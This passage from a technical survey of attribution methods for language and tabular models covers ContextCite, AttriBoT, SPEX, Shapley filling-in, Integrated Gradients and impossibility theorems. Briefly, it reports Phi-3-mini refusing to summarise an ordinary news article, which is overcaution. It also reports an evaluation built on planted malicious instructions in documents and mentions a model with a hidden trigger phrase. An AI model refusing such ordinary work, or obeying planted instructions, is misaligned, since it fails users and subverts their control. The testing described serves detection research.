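3. For each mask, give the model the remaining text and the question, and compute p, the probability that it would produce its original response word for word.
4. Convert p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a straight line can't respect the limits of 0 and 1.
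5. Fit a Lasso regression of the log odds on the masks. Each source's coefficient is its score.

To explain one sentence of the response, ContextCite uses the probability of that sentence and holds the earlier part of the response fixed. It doesn't generate a new response after each deletion. A deletion can therefore lower that probability even if the model would have made the same claim in other words.

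In one example, Llama-3-70B had to name an artist who worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It answered Steven Wilson, with the album *Grace for Drowning*. The highest scores were for the sentence with the album's release date (7.96), a list of his collaborators that includes King Crimson (5.17), and the sentence that names the album as his (4.88). A score of 7.96 means that including the sentence multiplies the estimated odds of the response by about 2,900.

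A regression with more features than data points would normally fail, but ContextCite can attribute an output to the sentences of a 98-sentence article using 32 runs, each with some sentences deleted. This works because independent masks make the columns of the regression nearly uncorrelated and only a few sentences usually matter. Under these conditions, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total.

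Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two with questions about Wikipedia text and one with news articles to summarise. They measured how far the response's log probability fell when they deleted the one, three or five top-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the ranking of random deletions by their effect on that probability. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and the removal of one source at a time. It also found sources with more influence than those found by Kernel SHAP, especially with few runs.

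These tests show that the scores predict the effects of deletion, which is what the regression is fitted to do. In a separate test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in documents and checked whether ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source. They report a success rate of more than 95%, but the results are uneven. ContextCite ranked the instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, the rate was 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 attacks written by an optimisation algorithm.

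One apparent miss was arguably correct. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than to the planted text. The model also refused without the planted text.

The linear surrogate can fail when several sources contain the same information, because the response changes only if all of them are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the surrogate's predictions on a few deletions that were not used to fit it. The method can also miss indirect causes. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the method may attribute the second sentence to no source, because it follows from the first, which stays in place when sources are removed.

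*Tokengeist* (2026) looks for indirect causes in conversations with AI agents by tracing a statement to earlier steps and then tracing those steps in turn. This helps whether the scores at each step come from ContextCite or from attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. ContextCite sometimes recovered the links between steps better (55.3 against 52.3 for Phi-4-mini on one benchmark), but it needed 64 model runs per call, while attention needed one.

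### Removing one source at a time

The simplest alternative to random deletion is leave-one-out attribution, which deletes each source separately. For a response R to a question Q with documents C, the score of source sᵢ is

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

This requires one run per source plus one for the full text. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways of making it cheaper:

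- **Caching.** Much of the model's work on the text before the deleted source is the same every time. Storing the results halves the computation in theory and gave a speedup of about 1.6 in practice.
- **Working from paragraphs to sentences.** The program first deletes whole paragraphs, then examines sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed effects of deleting its sentences.
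- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes the probability of the large model's response. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's at 8 billion parameters and 0.88 at 1 billion.

Together these can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matches ContextCite's accuracy with several orders of magnitude less computation. However, they define accuracy as agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite does not try to estimate. For the message with three insults, a perfectly accurate method by this standard would give every insult a score of zero.

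Using the smaller model also requires some caution, because the correlations come from question answering, where models of the same family can be expected to rely on the same sentences. If an investigator suspects that the large model has an unusual behavior, such as responding to a hidden trigger phrase, they can't assume that the small one shares it.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier shortcuts for having no accuracy guarantee for modern models. They treat the removal of each token as a matter of degree, from 0, where the token is fully present, to 1, where the model can't attend to it. Their algorithm estimates how the output responds to small changes in each token's degree of removal, including the curvature of the response, and extrapolates to full removal.

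The method needs a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε to keep the error to at most about ε, however long the prompt is. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee depends on a stability condition: the higher-order terms of the extrapolation must shrink quickly. Their evidence that language models satisfy this condition comes from experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The method also needs access to the model's internals, whereas ContextCite needs only output probabilities.

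### Interactions between inputs

A linear surrogate gives each part of the input its own score, so it can't represent how one part's effect depends on another. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Methods that score words individually gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores for sentiment, although each word is negative on its own.

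Suppose a simplified sentiment model returns 1 if two words are both present or both absent, and −1 if only one is present. When both are present, leave-one-out gives each word a score of 2, because removing either one changes the output from 1 to −1. The Shapley values are both zero, because adding a word is as likely to lower the output by 2 as to raise it by 2. A linear regression that weights the four combinations equally also gives both words zero, with an R-squared of zero. None of these scores shows that each word's effect depends on whether the other is present.

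SPEX fits a richer surrogate. Let sᵢ be 1 if part i is present and −1 if it isn't. We can write any function of the masks as

f = Σ F(T) × (the product of sᵢ over every i in T)

with one term for each set T of parts. In the simplified review, F equals 1 for the pair {never, fails} and zero for every other set. There are 2ⁿ terms for n parts, but Kang and colleagues observe that only a few are usually large. They design the masks using an error-correcting code, which lets them find the large terms without checking all of them.

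SPEX works for inputs of around 1,000 parts, whereas earlier interaction methods handled about 20. For long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more accurately than single-feature methods. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the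 original puzzle. That is a plausible guess about mechanism, but the interaction only shows that these words jointly push the model towards the wrong answer.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input of 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about a tenth by using the fact that when a large set of parts interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually do too. Gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, learn such patterns easily. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the outputs from random masks and extracts the interactions from them. It reconstructed outputs roughly 15% to 25% more accurately than a Lasso, the kind of regression ContextCite uses.

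Butler and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that SHAP has a negative R-squared on such tasks. The example of the three insults shows that this can happen even when the Shapley values are exact.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents ProxySHAP, a method closely related to ProxySPEX. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest terms F(T) before it calculates any Shapley-type score, which can lose information. On one dataset it discarded more than 48% of the terms even at a cutoff of 0.999. ProxySHAP avoids this by calculating the interaction scores directly from the trees. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also tries to reduce the number of runs, by learning one surrogate that transfers across examples instead of fitting a new one for each.

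Whether the extra detail justifies the extra model runs depends on the task. In the ProxySPEX experiments, an input of 100 sentences would need about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, compared with 32 to 256 for ContextCite. A user checking one citation will probably prefer a short list of sentences. A list of single words may mislead someone investigating why a model fails on a particular puzzle.

### What replaces a removed feature

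A model can't run with a hole in its input, so something has to stand in for whatever a method removes. In a loan application, "without income" could mean an income of zero, the average income, or an income typical of people with the applicant's job. Sarpong and Commey identify this choice as a major source of disagreement between attribution methods. They list three standard definitions of v(S):

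- **Single reference:** set the missing features to fixed values, such as zero.
- **Independent (or interventional):** draw the missing features from the data without regard to the features that remain, and average the outputs.
- **Conditional:** draw the missing features only from cases that match the features that remain, and average the outputs.

Independent and conditional filling-in generally give the same scores only if the features are independent. Otherwise, the scores can differ widely. For example, suppose a model computes f = x₂ and ignores its other input, x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₁ always equals x₂ in the data. We want to explain the output when both are 1.

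| Features present | Independent filling-in | Conditional filling-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Independent and conditional filling-in differ only when x₁ alone is present. Independent filling-in draws x₂ from all the data, so x₂ is 1 half the time. Conditional filling-in draws x₂ only from cases where x₁ is 1, and x₂ is always 1 in those cases.

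There are two orders in which to add the features, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. With independent filling-in,

φ₁ = ½(1/2 − 1/2) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1 − 1/2) + ½(1 − 1/2) = 1/2

With conditional filling-in,

φ₁ = ½(1 − 1/2) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4

φ₂ = ½(1 − 1/2) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4

The model ignores x₁, but conditional filling-in gives it half the credit.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, argue that independent filling-in is the correct choice because attribution asks a causal question about the model. They separate a feature of the world, such as a person's age, from the number that the model receives as its input. Features of the world may affect one another or share causes. The inputs do not affect one another, and they are the only things that affect the output. If an experimenter overwrites x₁, the other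 inputs therefore keep their usual distribution:

E[f | do(x₁ = 1)] = E[f(1, x₂)]

The right-hand side is independent filling-in. Conditional filling-in instead calculates E[f | x₁ = 1], which belongs to the association level of Pearl's hierarchy. Conditional filling-in credits x₁ because x₁ is informative about x₂. On this view, earlier researchers were wrong to treat independent filling-in as a crude approximation to conditional filling-in and to try to improve SHAP by modelling the dependence between features.

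The main objection to filling in removed features independently is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. Finding the output with only x₁ present requires running the model on x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Training did not constrain the model's output for that input, yet the score may depend heavily on it.

Take a second model that returns x₂ except in the impossible case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where it returns 5. It agrees with the original model on every input that will ever arrive. But its output with only x₁ present is now ½(1) + ½(5) = 3, and its independent Shapley values are

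φ₁ = ½(3 − 1/2) + ½(1 − 1) = 1.25

φ₂ = ½(1 − 1/2) + ½(1 − 3) = −0.75

A bank that asked why an applicant got this output would learn that x₂ counted strongly against it, even though the output equals x₂ for every real applicant. Conditional filling-in uses only inputs that occur in the data, so it gives both models the same scores, 1/4 and 1/4.

Janzing and colleagues are right about what it means for an input to affect the model. The second model does respond to x₁, and an auditor who expects unusual inputs would want to know that. If x₁ records an applicant's sex, the conditional score of 1/4 for the original model could mislead a reader into thinking the model uses that entry. The conditional score is still useful for checking whether the outputs track sex, either directly or through other inputs. It is closely related to the correlation of 0.8 between length and the output of a moderation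 model that ignores length. The independent score is related to the model's weights, and for a linear model it is exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where x̄ᵢ is the feature's average.

Conditional filling-in also requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which is hard when there are many. Independent filling-in needs only the model and a sample of data, but its scores are less trustworthy when features are strongly dependent. An analyst can check how many of the altered inputs are impossible and whether leaving them out changes the scores.

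The same problem arises with text, where methods usually either delete words or cover them with a placeholder. ContextCite deletes sentences, while SPEX and ProxySPEX substitute a mask symbol. Deleting a sentence leaves a shorter document that a user could have supplied, so it is more realistic than many altered rows of a table. But the deletion can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The second sentence's score would then reflect both the loss of a fact about Charlie and the addition of a false claim about John.

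Liaw and colleagues also note that researchers haven't agreed on how to weaken a token gradually, and that some methods don't satisfy their stability condition.

### Correct about the model, misleading about the world

An attribution score can describe a model accurately and still be a bad guide to action. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn about this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP project's own documentation. Scott Lundberg, who helped invent SHAP, is a co-author.

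They simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they know the true effect of every feature, and train a model to predict who will renew. SHAP ranks discounts, advertising spending and reported bugs as the three most important features for the model's predictions. The predicted chance of renewal rises with the number of bugs a customer reports and falls with the size of the discount.

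| Feature | Effect on the model's prediction | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None |
| Strength of the economy | Positive | Positive |

This happens because people who need the product use it more, run into more bugs, report them more often and usually renew. Sales staff also offer the largest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. Need for the product is a confounder in both cases, but the data has no column for it, so the model uses bug reports and discounts as proxies.

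The model and SHAP are both working correctly. A model that uses bug reports is useful to a finance team that wants to forecast revenue. But the scores would badly mislead a manager who asks how to keep more customers, since they seem to imply that more bugs and smaller discounts would help.

Advertising's misleading score is harder to notice because people expect advertising to work. In the simulation, the company advertises more to heavy users and to people who have recently upgraded, and both groups tend to renew anyway. The model's training favours simplicity, so it uses advertising spending as a summary of usage and recent upgrades instead of using those two features directly. Only the economy's score matches its true effect, because the economy varies independently of the other features.

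Dillon and colleagues use data on the confounders to correct the score for advertising, with a technique called double machine learning. They predict advertising spending from the features that might confound it, predict renewal from the same features, and then test whether the unexplained part of spending predicts the unexplained part of renewal. They correctly find no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same technique can't correct the scores for discounts and bug reports, because nobody recorded how much each customer needed the product. To learn whether discounts work, the company would have to assign some of them at random.

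## What an attribution score leaves undetermined

The SHAP scores for the subscription service described the model correctly but were misleading about the customers. Correct scores can also leave basic questions about the model itself unanswered.

Three functions each take two inputs that are either 0 or 1. AND returns 1 if both inputs are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one input is 1, and the third function returns the average of the inputs. We want to explain each function's output at (1, 1) relative to a baseline of (0, 0), so deleting an input means setting it to 0.

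| Function | Output at (0, 0) | Output after deleting one input | Output at (1, 1) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

To see why the scores agree, let t be the output when only one input is present. Each input arrives first half the time and second half the time, so

φ₁ = φ₂ = ½(t − 0) + ½(1 − t) = ½

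The t cancels, so the scores give no information about what happens when someone deletes an input. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that Shapley scores of this kind always split an interaction equally among the inputs involved. AND consists entirely of an interaction worth 1, so each input scores 1/2. In OR, each input is worth 1 by itself, and the interaction of −1 subtracts 1/2 from each, which again leaves scores of 1/2.

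Attribution scores unavoidably lose some information. A function of ten binary inputs has 1,024 outputs, one for each combination of inputs, and ten scores can't describe them all. This is a problem when the user needs the missing information.

### Integrated Gradients

The same ambiguity affects Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for models with continuous inputs. It builds on the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes in response to a very small change in an input.

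A gradient can miss a large effect. Sarpong and Commey give an example that corresponds to the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened by then. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

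Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the score is 0.993, because integrating the slope from the baseline to the input gives the total change in the output. With several inputs, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) under mild smoothness conditions, so Integrated Gradients is complete, like SHAP.

Integrated Gradients can be applied to AND and OR by writing them as x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which also work for values between 0 and 1. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The gradient for each input is α in AND and 1 − α in OR, and both average 1/2 along the line. The third function's gradient is 1/2 everywhere. Integrated Gradients therefore gives all three functions the same scores as SHAP.

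The plain gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for AND, 0 for OR and 1/2 for the average. Each value equals the drop in output when an input is deleted, because each function is linear in each input when the other is fixed.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two models can receive the same scores from any complete and linear method and still differ in the respect the user is asking about.

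Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model, and an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test:

1. Let x be her application, j the income feature and δ the largest change in income that she has in mind.
2. Write down two possible behaviours within that range. Under g₀ the output rises with income, and under g₁ it falls.
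3. Let F₀ be the set of all models that follow g₀ in that range, and F₁ the set of all that follow g₁. The null hypothesis is that the bank's model belongs to F₀.
4. Choose a rule h that takes the attribution scores and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases:

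specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h over all models in F₀

sensitivity = the smallest value of h over all models in F₁

The worst case matters here because the applicant doesn't know which model the bank has. Similarly, the error rate of an ordinary significance test must hold for every possibility the null hypothesis allows.

A perfect rule would have a specificity and sensitivity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects at random with probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that, for every complete and linear attribution method and every rule h,

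specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- **The baseline reaches outside the range.** The feature must be able to take values on both sides of the range that the user is asking about, and the baseline must give some probability to values outside that range. If the baseline is the training data, a single suitable training example is enough.
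- **The models are flexible enough.** The class of possible models must include functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the range and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, can represent any such function if they are large enough.

The proof covers SHAP with independent filling-in, the more common version in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling-in but leave it to future work.

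### Why the scores can't separate the models

The proof uses a narrow form of linearity. If a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Together with completeness, this fixes the score for income:

score = fⱼ(xⱼ) − (the average of fⱼ over the baseline)

where fⱼ is the part of the model that uses income. The formula uses the output at the applicant's own income and the average output at baseline incomes, but it contains nothing about what happens just above or below her income.

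For example, suppose her income is 1, the baseline income is 0 and δ is 0.2. For incomes between 0.8 and 1.2, model A returns the income itself and model B returns 2 minus the income, so both return 1 for her application. Below 0.8, each model's output follows a straight line to 0.5 at the baseline. The score for income is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in both models, although a small raise would help her in model A and hurt her in model B.

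We could also make model A's line reach 2 at the baseline, so that its score for income is −1 even though a small raise would still help. We can give any local behaviour any score by adjusting the line.

The inequality holds because one can build a model from F₀ and another from F₁ that have the same scores. The rule depends only on the scores, so it returns the same h for both. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h, so their sum is at most 1.

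So a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that made the second inference. In it, Ruishan Liu and colleagues inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' overall result.

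The theorem applies to two common tasks: telling people how to change their input to get a better output (algorithmic recourse), and finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a diagnostic model should ignore but may not.

### From the worst case to trained networks

Scores may usually work even when a worst-case theorem holds. Bilodeau and colleagues first check this possibility for the simple class of models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

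The slope at x = 1 is na − 1, while a complete and linear method gives the score a(1 − m) − 1, where m is the baseline average of xⁿ. The slope and the score have opposite signs when a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). For n = 2 and m = 1/2, that range is 0.5 to 2, and a falls within it 29% of the time. The paper concludes that for m between 1/2 and 1, the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

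The formula for the score holds only if the baseline average of x is zero, a condition that the proof uses but the proposition omits. This condition makes a large difference. With n = 2 and a single baseline at x = 0.75, the sign would be wrong only about 2.5% of the time, because the score then reflects the model's behaviour close to the input.

They also ran experiments on trained networks, using five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random seeds and computed scores for 20 test examples.

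To find the true answers, they shifted one feature to 20 values within 10% of its range on either side and ran the network on each version. For the recourse task, they checked whether the output was higher on average after upward shifts than after downward ones. For the spurious-feature task, they checked whether the output varied unusually strongly, measured against the 80th percentile of a comparison sample. They then tested how well each of 40 thresholds on the score predicted these answers.

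SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better but failed in many cases: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On images, all five methods were comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tabular data may be simple enough for gradients to work.

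The recourse results partly reflect how the test uses the scores. For a linear model, the SHAP score for income is β(x − x̄), so when β is positive, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score even though more income would help her. In the test, a low score counts as evidence that raising the feature won't help. The test would therefore perform at roughly chance level even on a linear model if the features were spread evenly around their averages. Yet dividing the score by x − x̄ would recover β exactly.

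This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. With the minimum, x − x′ is never negative.

The spurious-feature test uses only the size of the score, so the sign problem can't explain its poor results. The image results are harder to generalise because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people usually read attribution maps by region. Neither point affects the theorem, which covers every way of reading the scores.

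### Running the model instead

Someone who wants to know what happens when an input disappears can delete it and run the model again. One run distinguishes AND, OR and the average. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely, then testing it by running the model.

This takes more work if the user doesn't know which change to look for. Suppose the output should stay at zero as a feature moves through a range of width δ, and the user wants to detect any rise of at least ε. Suppose also that the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature. If it reaches ε at some point, it must stay above zero within a distance ε/L of that point, which gives a window of width 2ε/L. A random value from the range lands in this window with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so after n random values

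sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Specificity is 1, because a model that ignores the feature never produces a positive output.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of landing in the window, so five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. If 10 features can change together, such as 10 pixels of a watermark, the chance per run falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% then takes roughly 20,000 runs, and their formula gives about 22,000. For 20 features, the formula gives about 210 million. They also prove that, in the worst case, no strategy for choosing the runs can avoid this exponential growth.

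Even these figures hold only if the whole window lies inside the range. If the output rises only in a corner, where all 10 features are at their limits, the window is half as wide for each feature, and the search needs about 1,000 times as many runs.

Direct testing therefore takes little work when the question is specific and involves a few features, but testing every combination of many features is infeasible. Attribution scores could help the user choose what to test, as long as the user then runs the test.

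### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, ContextCite, leave-one-out scores or plain gradients because they are not complete, but they can still be unreliable. For example, leave-one-out distinguishes AND from OR at (1, 1), yet it gave each of the three insults in the moderation example a score of zero.

A user can also choose baseline values that all lie within the range she is asking about, in which case the theorem's first assumption fails. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, 2024) takes a related approach by matching Shapley values to altered inputs that other algorithms have already found. Across four datasets and 12 models, the resulting edits reached the same target effects while changing 26–45% as many features. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method starts with changes that have the desired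 effect instead of inferring them from scores alone.

The assumption about flexible models excludes linear ones, for which SHAP and Integrated Gradients do recover the coefficients. Ruling out interactions wouldn't be enough, since models A and B have none. For a model without interactions, an analyst could compare SHAP scores at several nearby incomes and see whether they rise or fall. But she would learn this from the change in the scores, and she could learn the same thing from the outputs.

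Another objection is that models like A and B may be rare among trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that there are uncountably many such pairs, that the polynomial models fail often, and that real networks give similar results. But training could still rarely produce any of those pairs, and the polynomial result depends on the baseline. The experiments on real networks are the best of the three replies. They show that the problem also occurs outside artificial models, but they used small networks and narrow tests, so they don't establish how common it is in larger models.

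People also combine scores with other knowledge, but the theorem concerns only what someone can infer from the scores without further assumptions about the model or how it was trained. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies which assumptions would help. It begins with all the functions that the model could be, given what the user knows and the prediction she has received. An explanation is informative if it makes this set less complex, meaning that the functions left in it are less able to fit random noise.

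| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Any decision tree | A decision tree of small depth |
| Counterfactual (a changed input that gets a different output) | Any differentiable function | A function with a limited rate of change |

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties of their models, or confirm that an explanation also holds for nearby inputs. They call current explanations of single predictions "meaningless" without one of these steps, and doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

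That conclusion is too strong. Even if the model could be any differentiable function, an applicant can infer from a positive gradient that a small enough increase in the feature would raise her score. This may be all she wants to know, even though the gradient doesn't reduce the complexity of the remaining possible models. The results are more convincing for an auditor who wants to predict how a model will treat other people.

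Bilodeau and colleagues recommend gradients mainly for very small changes. They argue that the gradient can detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing, however small the change is. But how small the change must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at one point and steep right beside it. A limit on curvature, as in the results of Günther and colleagues, would solve this problem.

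Bilodeau and colleagues also compare their theorem with two related results, including a 2022 proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven. It shows that methods whose scores change continuously with the input can fail at recourse, which means advising people how to change their input to get a better decision, near points where the best direction switches. Suppose a model accepts applicants whose value on some feature is below −1 or above 1. An applicant just above 0 should raise the value and one just below 0 should lower it, so a continuous score has to pass through zero in between and will give some applicants no advice.

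Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed in the same year that any method based on altering the input has some region where its scores don't match the model. Bilodeau and colleagues go further for complete and linear methods by showing that the mismatch can occur in the very region around the input that the user asked about.

### When retraining changes the ranking

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its attribution scores even when the data and the accuracy stay much the same. *Signal or noise?* (2026) reports this for networks that classify electrocardiograms. All the networks performed well, but attribution maps from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52.

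*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026 by three independent researchers, argues that such instability is unavoidable when features are collinear. It considers rankings of features by their overall importance and defines three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
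- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP scores.)

The proof that no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once is short. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. Income gets the higher score in one trained model, and the debt ratio gets the higher score in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, so it isn't faithful to that model.

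The result depends on the premise that two such models exist, which the preprint calls the Rashomon property. The preprint argues for this premise mainly from symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model with the two scores swapped. A training process that favours neither feature should therefore produce each ranking half the time.

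When two features are correlated, whichever one the first tree in a gradient-boosted model happens to split on absorbs most of their shared signal, leaving less for the other. The preprint's basic formula predicts that the favoured feature's score will be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3, but in the preprint's simulations with one-split trees, the trees used the favoured feature only about twice as often as the other.

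The preprint appears not to have been through peer review. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified that the central theorem's conclusion follows from its premise, but not that real features satisfy the premise. In the preprint's simulations, two features with a correlation of 0.7 never swapped order once their true effects were 1.1 and 0.9 instead of equal. At a correlation of 0.9, the same difference in effects produced swaps 48% of the time in one set of results and never in another. SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so the preprint is also wrong to describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that the two can't coexist.

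The preprint's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them, so the problem may well be common. How much it matters depends on the question. Suppose an auditor uses SHAP to check whether a single model relies on a stand-in for a protected attribute, such as postcode for race. The preprint calls this audit a "coin flip" because retraining could reverse the result. But an auditor of a deployed model wants to know about that model. If another seed would have produced a model that relies on different features, audits of the two models should disagree.

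Stability matters more to someone who wants to learn which features are important in the data. The preprint recommends averaging the size of SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. Reporting ties gives up completeness, which seems reasonable if the data don't favour either feature.

Finding out which of two correlated features has the larger causal effect in the world requires intervention. Suppose one feature has effect β + δ and the other β − δ, and we want to know which is which. We set one feature to chosen values, but the other partly follows, so that a correlation of ρ remains. The two hypotheses then predict slopes that differ by 2δ(1 − ρ), and the number of observations must be at least

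n ≥ (z_α + z_η)² σ² / [4δ²(1 − ρ)²]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z_α and z_η are constants set by the acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. With rates of 5% and 20%, σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the minimum is about 155 observations if the intervention breaks the correlation completely. If a correlation of 0.9 remains, it is about 15,500. That is 100 times as many, whereas the variance inflation factor at the same correlation is only 5.3.

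An analyst who can set a model's inputs separately can isolate the effect of one by changing it and holding the other fixed. She often can't do this with high-level features such as length and hostility, so she may need far more rewritten messages to separate their effects, or a better way of rewriting them.

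## Tests of attribution on models whose true dependence is known

Attribution is most valuable when it reveals something unknown about a model, but it is also hardest to check then. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The centre's images carry a timestamp, and more of its patients have cancer, so the network may learn to use the timestamp. A developer who suspects this can run the same X-ray with and without the timestamp. But developers can't list every such artefact in advance, so they inspect saliency maps, which show the attribution score of each pixel. A map that highlights the lungs looks reassuring even if the network actually relies on the timestamp.

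Several common checks don't establish whether an attribution is correct. Agreement with a doctor's judgement shows that an attribution map is plausible, but a network can reach the doctor's diagnosis in another way. Deleting the top-scoring features and watching the output fails for a message with three insults if removing any one of them changes nothing. Retraining the network without a feature can also mislead, because the new network may reach the same accuracy with a feature that the original never used. Bilodeau and colleagues measured what trained networks truly depend on by altering their inputs, but this method covers only the alterations that the tester thinks of.

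### Planting a feature

Zhou and colleagues instead build a dataset in which an accurate model has to use a feature they have chosen:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. At r = 0.5 the new labels are coin tosses, and nothing in the original inputs predicts them.
2. Alter the inputs to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.
3. Train a model, and use it for the test only if its accuracy is well above max(r, 1 − r), the most that a model could expect without the planted feature.
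4. Add up the absolute attribution scores inside the region that the alteration can affect, and divide by the total for the whole input.

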